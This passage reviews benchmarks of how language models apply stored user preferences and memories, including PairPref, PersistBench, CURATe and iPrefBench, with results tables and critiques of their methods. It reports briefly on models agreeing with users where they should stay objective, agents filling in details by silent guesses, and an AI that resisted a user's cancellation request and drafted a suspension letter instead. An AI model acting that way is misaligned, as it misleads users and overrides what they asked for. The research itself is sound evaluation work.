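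Most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time when ten exchanges of unrelated chat separated it from the request. On questions about restaurants, GPT-4o followed it 7% of the time. Adding a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences raised this to 98%, so GPT-4o could find the preference but rarely used it unprompted. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o followed the preference only 23% of the time after 300 exchanges, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, followed it 98% of the time.

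*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* classes all 3,000 PrefEval items as cases in which the preference should dominate the answer, so PrefEval doesn't test whether a model leaves a preference out when it should. A model that applied every stored preference to every request would get full marks, but it would also recommend a steakhouse to a user who likes steak and is planning dinner with a vegetarian. The reminder that worked well on PrefEval would probably make that mistake more common.

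### The same preference and request in two situations

PairPref, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, tests each stored preference twice, changing only the situation and keeping the wording of the request the same. The preference should guide the answer in the matching situation but not in the conflicting one.

In one pair, the stored note says that the user needs their food hot and doesn't think anything milder is worth ordering. The request is "What should I order?" In the matching situation, the user is choosing dinner at a noodle place and isn't sharing the bowl. In the conflicting situation, someone is sharing the bowl and has been hiccuping since they tried the table sauce. The user never says that this person can't take much chili, so the model has to work it out.

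The 1,227 pairs cover 45 preferences about food, films, shopping and other everyday matters. The most common change, found in 296 pairs, is who the answer is for. Other changes involve companions, the occasion, the time available, money, the user's role, and the user's physical or emotional state. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs and a second model checked them. To remove pairs that a model might answer correctly without reading about the situation, Lu and colleagues gave a third model only the request and the possible replies. They discarded a pair if this model picked the preference-following reply more than once in three tries.

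The eight models they tested received the preference in a list of 16 memories, followed by the situation, sometimes a few exchanges of filler, and the request. The instructions said to use memories when relevant but not to force them into the answer. Each model did two tasks:

- In the selection task, it chose among four replies, which were the same in both situations. One followed the preference, one departed from it and said so, one departed from it without comment, and one answered a different question.
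- In the writing task, it wrote its own reply. DeepSeek V4 Flash then graded how far the reply relied on the preference and, separately, whether it suited the situation.

The main measure of whether a model distinguishes the two situations is

selectivity = U⁺ − U⁻

where U⁺ is the average use of the preference in matching situations and U⁻ is its average use in conflicting ones. A selected reply counts as 1 if it follows the preference and 0 if it doesn't. A written reply gets 1 for explicit or central reliance on the preference, 0.5 for implicit reliance and 0 for none. A model that always uses preferences has a selectivity of zero, and so does a model that never uses them. Perfect separation gives 100 points.

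Pair success is stricter because the model has to handle both situations correctly. In the selection task, it must choose the reply that follows the preference in the matching situation and one of the two replies that depart from it in the conflicting situation. In the writing task, it must use the preference in the matching situation and not at all in the conflicting one, and both replies must suit their situations.

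| Model | Selectivity when selecting | Pair success when selecting | Selectivity when writing | Used the preference in both written replies | Pair success when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 66.4% | 1.5 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6 | 59.5% | 6.8 | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 | 57.9% | 10.9 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6 | 58.4% | 3.3 | 90.8% | 5.7% |
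| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 | 57.9% | 14.0 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 | 55.2% | 10.7 | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.3 | 54.1% | 8.3 | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 17.7 | 23.6% | 2.8 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the eight models at selecting replies, but when it wrote its own, it used the preference almost as much in conflicting situations as in matching ones. The two tasks are scored differently, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison includes only the pairs in which a model selected correctly both times. Models still used the preference in both written replies in 71.8% to 92.2% of those pairs, so they often failed to write a suitable reply even when they could recognize one.

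One of Claude Opus 5's failures involved a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market hall counter. In the matching situation, the user's prepaid wristband has enough credit for anything on offer. In the conflicting situation, it has only enough for the self-serve urn. When selecting, Claude picked a pour-over in the first case and the house drip coffee in the second. When writing, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn, spend the money on a pastry and walk to a shop that makes coffee to order. The grader counted this as using the preference in the wrong situation.

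The grader's judgment is debatable. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the suggestion to buy a pastry instead. But the user had asked what to order at this counter with their credit, and much of the reply was about getting coffee somewhere else.

### What the controls rule out

When Lu and colleagues removed the situation from the prompt, selectivity in the selection task fell to about zero in all five models they tested this way, so the models had been using the situation to choose. When they removed the memories, written replies matched the preference much less often. GLM-5.3's average use in conflicting situations fell from 84.2 to 15.8 out of 100. The preferences in its replies therefore came from the memories and weren't just popular suggestions.

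Without the memories, models in the selection task could no longer see the preference, but they still picked the preference-following reply 28 to 37 points more often in the matching situation than in the conflicting one. That is more than half the gap measured with the memories present. Many of the correct selections may therefore have come from matching a reply to the situation without weighing the preference, so the selection scores probably overstate how well models judge when a preference applies.

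Cutting the list of memories from 16 items to five also made little difference, as did moving the memories from the system instructions to the user's message or to earlier dialogue.

A model also could not have solved the task by checking whether the preference was on topic. A classifier that saw the preference and the request but not the situation recommended using the preference in 99.4% of pairs. When a classifier also saw the situation and had to decide specifically whether the preference applied, it classified it as applicable in 87.9% of matching situations and 25.2% of conflicting ones. So a model can make this judgment fairly well when that is its only task.

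The researchers also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the models that a preference can be true of the user without applying to the current request. In the selection task, this cut Claude Opus 5's use of the preference in conflicting situations from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it also cut use in matching situations from 76.4% to 67.6%. Seven of the eight models used the preference less often where it did apply.

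The prompt helped less with written replies. Among the five models with results, GPT-6 Astra improved most, from 17.9% to 26.8% pair success. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made smaller gains, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may take a stored preference as a goal and reason about how to achieve it, without first considering whether it should. Claude's advice about the coffee fits that account. They also suggest that the four ready-made replies help because they show the model that it could set the preference aside. Both ideas are plausible, but PairPref doesn't test either.

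### How far to trust the written scores

PairPref excludes any pair in which a written reply hedged between following the preference and departing from it, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company." It does so because the model already knows whether the user has company, so a reply like this avoids the decision. But real requests are often less clear, and then a hedged reply may be the best one available, because it tells the user what the choice depends on without making them answer a question.

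This rule, together with missing or invalid outputs, removed 74 to 216 pairs per model. If every removed pair counted as a success, Gemini 3.5 Flash would rise from 18.3% to about 29%, and Grok 4.6 from 3.6% to about 9%. No model would reach 30%, so the exclusion lowers the scores but can't explain the main result.

A bigger concern is that the conflicting situations include both preferences that don't apply and preferences that something else outweighs. When a preference is outweighed, partly following it can be better than ignoring it. The user at the noodle place still wants spicy food, but their companion's comfort matters more, so a good host might order a mild bowl and ask for chili oil on the side. One of PairPref's own departing replies does this. If a model wrote the same thing, the grader could reasonably call it implicit use of the preference, and the pair would fail. The same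 rule would count against an assistant that found the client a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes and a good steak.

That can explain only some of the failures. GLM-5.3 averaged 84.2 out of 100 for preference use in conflicting situations. Each reply scores 0, 50 or 100, so at least 68% of its replies must have relied on the preference explicitly or centrally. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 64.7, the figure is at least 29%.

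The human checks are inconclusive. Two people judged 200 pairs and agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied. But the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of these pairs before the check, and they had tested the models on the original versions. In 16 of the revised pairs, both people thought the preference applied only in the situation where it supposedly didn't. They confirmed the original labels for all 93 unrevised pairs.

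Nobody checked the grades for written replies, so the figures of 3.6% to 18.3% depend on one model's grading. The grader can at least detect when a preference is missing, since its scores dropped sharply when the models had no memories to use. The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that models use preferences too readily when they write.

### Comparing models with people

RPEval, the test in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, includes human scores, which PairPref lacks. People and four models received a stored preference and a request, and chose whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. When the right choice was to ignore it, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

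Guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time. Three of the models did worse than that, so their errors came from a consistent lean toward using preferences, not just from confusion about which ones mattered. The task got much harder with several preferences at once. People labeled the whole set correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

Unlike PairPref, RPEval doesn't hold the request fixed, and the request itself usually shows why the preference is irrelevant. In one case, a user who likes plenty of protein asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables, and GPT-4.1 suggests chicken rolls, a beef salad and shrimp. In another, a user who enjoys challenging routes asks for a family-friendly drive with children, and GPT-4.1 proposes an unpaved gravel road and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall. Both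 answers follow the user's own taste even though the request is for someone else.

In written answers, the larger models rarely ignored an irrelevant preference. GPT-5 did so in 7% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 6% and DeepSeek-V3 in 2%. All three were right at least 96% of the time when the preference should have supported or dominated the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, ignored irrelevant preferences 46% of the time. The paper calls this "inverse scaling", meaning that more capable models do worse. Four models are weak evidence for such a trend, especially since Qwen2.5-7B was the worst of them at choosing the label "ignore".

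The human score may be a little too high. A language model supplied the original labels, and when an annotator disagreed with one, the researchers showed them the model's reasoning. They kept the case if the annotator conceded the mistake and discarded it otherwise. People might concede too easily to a well-written explanation, but initial agreement was already about 92%, so this can't explain a gap of 48 points or more. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so PairPref is the better guide to current performance.

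#### Why irrelevant preferences get into the answer

The RPEval paper attributes this to "attraction bias", a tendency to repeat and build on words that are already in the prompt. In its example, a user who likes a lively home and often organizes small reunions asks for Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference, but became much more likely with it, and the suggestions started to sound like party plans.

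This shows that an irrelevant note can affect a model's wording, but it is a single example that the researchers picked. The effect on wording also can't fully explain the mistake, because the models made the same mistake when they only had to choose a label, and the label "ignore" doesn't use any words from the preference.

#### Asking how else the user would have put it

The researchers' remedy, RP-Reasoner, applies the same idea as the rational speech act model. It considers what the user would probably have said if they had wanted the preference to matter:

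P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Here q is the request, m is the stored preferences, and i is a possible intent, such as wanting the assistant to ignore a preference. The first term on the right is how likely a user with that intent would be to word the request this way. The language model estimates this by comparing the actual request with an ideal request for each intent. The second term is how plausible the intent is for someone with these preferences. RP-Reasoner ranks the intents by each term and picks the one with the best combined rank.

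For example, a client who wanted steak when dining with a vegetarian would have good reason to say so, because nobody would otherwise expect it. This client asked only for a table across town, which suggests that they didn't have steak in mind.

With a single stored preference, the method raised the share of GPT-4.1's written answers that correctly ignored an irrelevant preference from 6% to 70%, and the model was still almost always right when the preference mattered. With several irrelevant preferences, the share of answers that handled all of them correctly rose from zero to 63%.

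However, when one to three of the preferences were relevant and the rest were not, GPT-4.1 handled the whole set correctly in only 1% of written answers, the same as without the method. It reached 20% on these mixed sets when it only had to label the preferences. In written answers, RP-Reasoner therefore helped GPT-4.1 ignore a whole list of preferences but not pick out the relevant ones. This would be a problem for a client whose notes mention both a steakhouse and a nut allergy, because the assistant could ignore the allergy too.

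The paper also reports that RP-Reasoner resolved nearly 80% of the failures collected from a large commercial assistant. But an ordinary prompt already handled every preference correctly in 48% of those cases, compared with 73% for RP-Reasoner, so the improvement was only 25 percentage points.

### Writing to somebody else

Preferences can also concern how an assistant writes. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, had models write formal messages on a user's behalf to recipients such as a loan officer, a landlord or a court clerk. Each of ten invented users had about 150 facts and preferences in memory. Five of these were preferences about style, for example that the assistant should be humorous, use emojis or call the user "Rambo". Some suited a formal message, such as putting key points in bold, and others didn't. The researchers measured two rates:

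misapplication rate = preferences wrongly applied ÷ preferences that should be left out  
appropriate application rate = preferences rightly applied ÷ preferences that should be applied

For a good assistant, the first rate is low and the second is high. The researchers then added an instruction to include only the preferences that suited the task and suppress any that would violate its norms. The table shows both rates before and after they added this instruction.

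| Model | Misapplied | Appropriately applied | Misapplied, with the instruction | Appropriately applied, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Some of the mistakes would have embarrassed the user. One message told a tenant screening company that the applicant's rental history was as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention. Another described a legal dispute in the style of a school newsletter. All ten models in the study could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so poor recall didn't cause these mistakes. Turning on a model's reasoning mode raised both rates. In one reasoning trace, the model went through the unsuitable preferences and checked off each one it had included.

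Yoon and colleagues conclude that models turn personalization up or down as a whole instead of choosing which preferences fit. That describes some of the smaller models, such as Mistral 7B, which misapplied only 38% of unsuitable preferences but also applied only 50% of suitable ones. It doesn't describe the four models in the table very well. They applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate, yet Gemini 3 Pro misapplied more than twice as many unsuitable ones as GPT-5.2. The added instruction cut Gemini's rate of misapplying unsuitable preferences by 74 percentage points and its rate of applying suitable ones by only four.

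That result is far better than what PairPref's stricter prompt achieved, probably for several reasons. The standard prompt in BenchPreS said that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", so some of the original mistakes may have come from following that instruction. The right answers were also unusually clear, because three of the paper's authors labeled the cases and kept only those on which they all agreed. Leaving out an emoji is also easier than leaving out a steakhouse, because the assistant doesn't have to find a replacement.

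### Tests designed to provoke mistakes

Two other tests look for over-personalization more broadly. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on 1,700 questions. It checked for irrelevant personal references, agreement with a user's mistakes or one-sided views, and similar-sounding answers to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%.

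Their "baiting" questions, which sound related to something the user likes but aren't about it, are the closest to the client dinner. On these, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 without memory, 59.0 with simple retrieval of past conversations, and between 36.6 and 46.2 with three more elaborate memory systems. A model without memory can't bring a user's tastes into an answer, so its score is a ceiling rather than a realistic goal. Comparing the memory systems is more useful. MEMOS, which did worst on the baiting questions, was the best at answering questions about the user's past, with 78% correct against 49% for simple retrieval.

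Hu and colleagues found that models gave each word of the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. This result fits the idea that memories crowd out the request, but attention alone doesn't show what caused an answer. Filtering or condensing the memories before giving them to the model raised the scores by up to 20%. The methods with the largest gains often made the model worse at recalling facts about the user.

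*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models. The median model failed 53% of the cases in which a memory from one part of the user's life could leak into an unrelated request, and 97% of the cases in which a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user when it should have been objective.

These failure rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also gave each model three attempts at each case and counted the case as a failure if any attempt went wrong. A model that failed 53% of cases by this rule could have gone wrong in as few as 22% of its individual replies. When the researchers shuffled the memories among the cases at random, failures fell by a factor of between two and 12,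 so models mostly went wrong when there was a misleading link between the memory and the request. One recurring mistake was applying the user's characteristics to another person, such as choosing the client's favorite steakhouse for a guest.

### When the preference still has to count

A model could do well on most of these cases by ignoring its memories, so Pulipaka and colleagues included 100 cases in which a memory should shape the answer. GPT-4o let memories leak in only 13% of cases, but it failed 53% of the cases that needed a memory. Claude Opus 4.5 let memories leak in 18% of cases and failed only 2% of those that needed one, so a model can avoid most leaks and still use its memories when they are relevant.

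When the software passed on only the memories that closely resembled the request, leaks fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. The same weakness produced a macaron recipe with almond flour for a user with a nut allergy. A prompt that told the model to sort memories by relevance balanced the two kinds of error better than one that told it to ignore memories by default.

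An older test, CURATe (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024), covers cases in which ignoring a memory could be dangerous. In each conversation, a user mentions a severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma, and then asks some trivia questions. In the harder versions, the user also says that a partner or friend would love to do something that conflicts with this need. Finally, the user asks excitedly whether they should all go ahead. The test has five versions with 337 cases each. To pass, a model has to mention the user's need and take proper account of it, but it doesn't have to advise against the activity.

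The ten models included OpenAI's o1 and other leading models of the time. Even the models rated most harmless recommended things that were obviously dangerous for the user. They sometimes gave too much weight to the companion's wishes and sometimes overlooked what the user had told them. Instructing the models to consider the user's risks and constraints helped significantly, but telling them to "be helpful and harmless" did not. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about today's assistants.

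CURATe's design is still useful because it reverses the client dinner. The assistant has to keep using what it remembers about the user despite the companion, whereas in PairPref the companion is often the reason to set that information aside. A model that always uses what it remembers could pass CURATe and fail PairPref, while one that ignores it whenever someone else is present could do the opposite. If the client has a nut allergy and the vegetarian guest suggests a restaurant known for its cashew curry, the assistant has to leave out the steakhouse and remember the allergy in the same reply.

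## Tests of inferring preferences from history and events

Lu and colleagues put the user's preference in the model's notes and changed only the situation. A real assistant often has no such note and has to work out what the user wants now from evidence such as three confirmation emails, a passing remark and some news about the user's life.

In most tests of this harder task, researchers decide what a user wants, generate a history that reflects it, and check whether a model can recover the preference from the history. This gives every question a known answer, which a real inbox wouldn't provide. But the researchers' answer counts as right even when a sensible person could read the history differently.

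The users are usually invented too, but *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) draws on records of real people's days. It compares 54 models under five conditions, ranging from no information about the user, through two weeks of records, to a near-ideal briefing.

### Finding the matching context

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, built 756 histories of users who want different things in different contexts. For example, a researcher asking for help with papers wants to focus on classical methods when the collaborator is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed before, but on computational methods when it is Dr. Park, who argued for them.

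Each history has eight past conversations and a new request, with a language model playing the user. The user starts each conversation by mentioning a context, such as a person, a place or a tool, and asking for help. The user then criticizes the replies, hinting at the preference without stating it, until the assistant satisfies it. The new request also mentions a context but leaves out the preference. The model being tested has to find the past conversations that share this context, work out what the user wanted in them, and write down the preference that applies now. In a second task, it writes a reply to the new request.

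The histories come in three kinds, with 252 of each:

- In a consistent history, at least one past conversation has the same context and preference as the new request.
- A contrastive history adds a different context in which the user wants the opposite.
- A changing history adds earlier conversations in which the user wanted the opposite in the same context.

To score an answer, GPT-4o split the true preference and the model's guess into short checklists. It then gave each item 1 for a full match with the other side, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none:

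precision = average match of the guessed items to the true preference  
recall = average match of the true items to the guess

A vague guess has low recall, and a guess that includes preferences from other contexts has low precision. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. The last column shows F1 when the model received only the conversations that shared the preference it had to infer.

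| Model | Precision | Recall | F1, consistent | F1, contrastive | F1, changing | F1, relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.1 | 64.6 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.0 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 40.1 | 63.5 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 52.1 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.2 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 66.5 |
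| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 30.7 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

These scores are poor, given that the new request and the conversations the model needs both mention Dr. Chen. Kim and colleagues read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. Of DeepSeek-R1's errors, 86% came from using a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40% of cases, and in another 50% it just restated the request or offered common sense. The models had much less trouble acting on a preference once they knew it. When DeepSeek-R1 was given the true preference, its replies scored 9.66 out of 10 for satisfying it, compared with 7.68 when it had to infer the preference from the whole history.

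Surprisingly, eight of the ten models did better on changing histories than on consistent ones. The two exceptions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, had the best overall F1 scores. Kim and colleagues traced the pattern to a bias toward recent conversations. In a changing history, the current preference comes after the old one, so a model that relies on the latest conversations tends to be right by luck. A model with this bias could book the steakhouse for the dinner because the client's last meal was a working lunch.

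*When Context Changes* (2026) isolates a similar effect. In one conversation, a user switches from visual learning to reading, and later mentions that visual was an earlier choice that no longer applies. When such a reminder was moved closer to the question, with its wording unchanged, Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference with the reminder in either position.

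The models tested in CUPID are now old. The test is also easier than the client dinner in one respect, because every history contains at least one conversation with the right context. The client has never taken a vegetarian to dinner, so the assistant has no matching occasion to find.

### When an event changes the preference

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated 360 users, each with six months of conversations. One user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the job but never says she wants a different style of answer. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick the reply that suits her current preference from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

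The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks to set a realistic rate of preference change. Participants named a new experience they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again at the next survey, about two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered incorrectly without the history, so a model that falls back on a popular answer will tend to score below chance. The models' wrong answers are more informative than these low scores. If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong options, 25% would go to the outdated preference. All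 25 models exceeded that share, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin.

CUPID and HorizonBench differ on whether it helps to show models only the relevant conversations. In CUPID, models gained 18 to 30 points from this. In HorizonBench, two of the newest models gained nothing, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. The results probably differ because CUPID's relevant conversations include the user's complaints, which reveal the preference. In HorizonBench, the chief executive's conversation about her new job doesn't mention Socratic discussion, so a model that finds the conversation still has to guess what the job changed.

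A careful person might make some of these errors too, though how many is debatable. In the survey, more than 80% of events did not change people's preferences, by the researchers' definition. An assistant told only about a promotion should probably expect the user's old preference to remain. HorizonBench would mark that answer wrong whenever the simulation had changed the preference. Some histories also include later conversations that reflect the new preference, and errors on those histories are harder to justify.

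A model can also notice that a preference has changed and still give advice that fits the old one. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tests noticing the change and adjusting the advice separately. When an event is the only clue to what the user wants, it is better for an assistant that can reach the user to ask than to guess.

### Inferring, asking and booking

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents that can ask the user questions. Each agent reads a log of 3,051 events in the life of an invented user, Jordan Avery, then carries out one of 130 requests by tapping and typing in 26 mock apps. A language model answers the agent's questions in Jordan's place.

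The requests are deliberately incomplete. "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow" omits the restaurant's name, the time and the size of the party. The log shows which restaurant is usual, so asking about it wastes Jordan's time. The agent has to ask for the time and party size because they aren't in the log. All scores in the table are percentages. A task counts as fully correct only if the agent carried out every required action and got every detail right.

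| Agent | Tasks fully correct | Required actions done | Correct on details in the log | Correct on details only Jordan knew | Needed details it asked for | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
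| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

The agents could work the apps. They booked and bought things competently, but often not the things Jordan wanted.

Ning and colleagues examined the failed runs of two agents by hand and named four types of error, two of which involve missing details. In a "silent default", the agent doesn't notice that a detail is missing and leaves the app's pre-filled value in place. One agent, asked to book a round trip for "a few days coming up", accepted the dates already on the screen. In a "silent guess", the agent notices the gap but fills it without asking. In one such case, the agent booked a car with too few seats for Jordan and friends.

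The other two errors concern details in the log. In a "wrong inference", the agent considers the log but misreads it. One agent was told to start recording Jordan's usual morning workout and chose a run, although Jordan had switched to cycling over the past month. In a "missed inference", the agent doesn't recognize that the log is relevant to the decision.

In the example of a missed inference, Jordan asks an agent to book a table tomorrow night at a nice Japanese restaurant. The agent picks Golden Gate Izakaya but leaves the seating at "No Preference", although Jordan chooses the seating for every reservation and usually sits at the bar in an izakaya. It also accepts the app's default party of two and the first free slot, at 7:00, but Jordan wanted a table for three at 7:30.

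The bar is a questionable answer, though, because the past bookings that Ning and colleagues list for this case were all for two people, and this one is for three. Three people who want to talk may prefer a table, and Jordan asked for "a table." An assistant should check whether the habit applies to this dinner.

The researchers tried to make the hidden details differ from the apps' defaults, so accepting a default fails more often in this test than it would in ordinary use. They also revised the log wherever the evidence for a habit was weak or mixed, which makes Jordan's preferences easier to infer than a real person's.

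A longer log helped the agents infer habits but did not help them recognize what was missing from it. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen 3.8-27B's score on details in the log rose from 35% to 63%, and the full log did not raise it further. As the log grew, the model asked Jordan for a smaller share of the details it needed, down from 33.6% to 21.2%, so a long log may make a guess seem safer than it is.

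Making the agents consider their questions before starting raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%. The model then asked for 85.0% of the details it needed, but more than half of its requests were unnecessary. Agents asked more readily when the obstacle was on the screen. In the 13 tasks where Jordan's preferred option was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual.

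Agents also matched Jordan's wishes less well in 11 tasks where the request contradicted an old habit, such as taking the cheapest ride. An assistant that trusts history over a current instruction can do more harm than one that overlooks a habit. *When History Overrides Intent* describes an experiment with 360 participants in which the AI sometimes openly resisted a request to cancel and sometimes wrote a suspension letter instead. When the AI wrote the suspension letter, 75% of people sent it, including 11 who said they ultimately wanted to cancel.

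### Acquiring a preference and planning with it

A wrong booking doesn't show whether the agent misread the user or understood the user and planned badly. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, a 2026 study of simulated household robots, separated the two. The agent sees three recordings of a person's behavior at home, then receives a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a different room. The recordings show several habits at once, so the agent has to work out which one matters for this instruction:

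Ŝ = the preference S that maximizes P(S | C, I, E)  
Â = the plan A that maximizes P(A | I, Ŝ, E)

C is the set of recordings, I is the instruction and E is the new room. The first line represents acquiring the preference, and the second represents planning with it.

Xu and colleagues compared three conditions, in which the model planned directly from the recordings, stated the preference before planning, or received the true preference and only had to plan. They counted the steps they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the reference plan. GPT-5.5 received text logs of the recordings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames.

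| Model and type of preference | Planned directly | Stated the preference first | Received the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, how to handle and store things | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, how to handle and store things | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, the order of tasks | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the order of tasks | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |

The reference plans averaged about 16 steps for handling and storage and 36 for the order of tasks. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models fail largely at acquiring the preference. That fits the results for handling and storage well, since the errors almost disappeared once the models had the right rule. It fits the results for task order less well. Even with the true preference, GPT-5.5's plans needed almost ten corrections, which is most of the number they needed when it had first stated its own guess.

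GPT-5.5 could also get many answers right from common sense. Without any recordings, it still named the right rule for handling or storage 82% of the time, compared with 92% when it had them. Its accuracy on the order of tasks, where common sense helps less, dropped from 78% to 19% without the recordings. A high score on handling or storage rules is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned something about a particular person. An assistant might likewise know that a vegetarian needs vegetarian food without having learned anything about the client.

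Models also have to apply the preferences they infer in new settings. GPT-5.5 identified the preferred order 87% of the time when the test took place in the same room as the recordings, and 78% of the time in a new room. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 68% to 52%. Xu and colleagues suggest that models working from video partly associate the habit with the room, although the two models differ in more than their input.

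The preference that Xu and colleagues supplied always applied, as in PrefEval, so their test couldn't detect a model that follows every preference it receives. This may explain why models produced near-perfect plans in their test but often wrote unsuitable replies in PairPref, even when given the preference.

### The value behind a choice

Describing a preference in words helps only if the description is accurate. Three lunches at a nearby steakhouse are equally consistent with liking steak and with wanting somewhere quick. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of explanation models favor.

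In one example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all the doctors practice family medicine. An assistant that learned the value behind the choices would look for any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned only the doctors' specialty would look for another family doctor.

The experiment first ties a value to a surface feature, then separates them:

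examples: the user always chooses (v₁, s₁) over (v₂, s₂)  
test: would the user choose (v₁, s₂) or (v₂, s₁)?

Here v₁ and v₂ are values, such as avoiding harm and justice, and s₁ and s₂ are surface features, such as formal and informal language. The value and the feature predict the user's choices equally well in the examples, but in the test the model has to choose between them. The deep value generalization rate is the share of answers that follow the value, so answering at random would give 0.50.

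The average rate across nine models was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.50. The rate barely changed between the shortest and longest lists of examples, but more examples could hardly have helped, because none separated the value from the feature. In three of five comparisons, the larger model in a family did slightly worse than the smaller one.

Because the evidence supports both answers, a low rate shows which explanation the models default to but doesn't prove that they misread the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that fits the value isn't always reasonable, and they describe the perfect overlap as a worst case. But explicit instructions to follow the value raised the rate only to 0.33. The models did well when the researchers instead told them which values the options embodied, so their difficulty seems to be working out which value connects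 a user's choices.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25. This looks like the opposite of Xu and colleagues' result, in which stating a preference before planning cut GPT-5.5's errors by 43% to 60%. The recordings in their study contained evidence for the right rule, so stating the rule could help the model follow it. In the Deep Value Benchmark, the models' reasoning often mentioned the surface features, which may have strengthened the wrong explanation. Those models were also older, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and their contemporaries.

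### How much three past choices can change

Price is a surface feature that appears in almost every record of a booking. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, measured how past choices affect what a model will spend on a user's behalf. Three models chose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms, which differed in features such as the view, the floor and access to the hotel's club. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers fitted a standard model of choice to the answers and calculated

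willingness to pay for feature k = −βₖ / β_price

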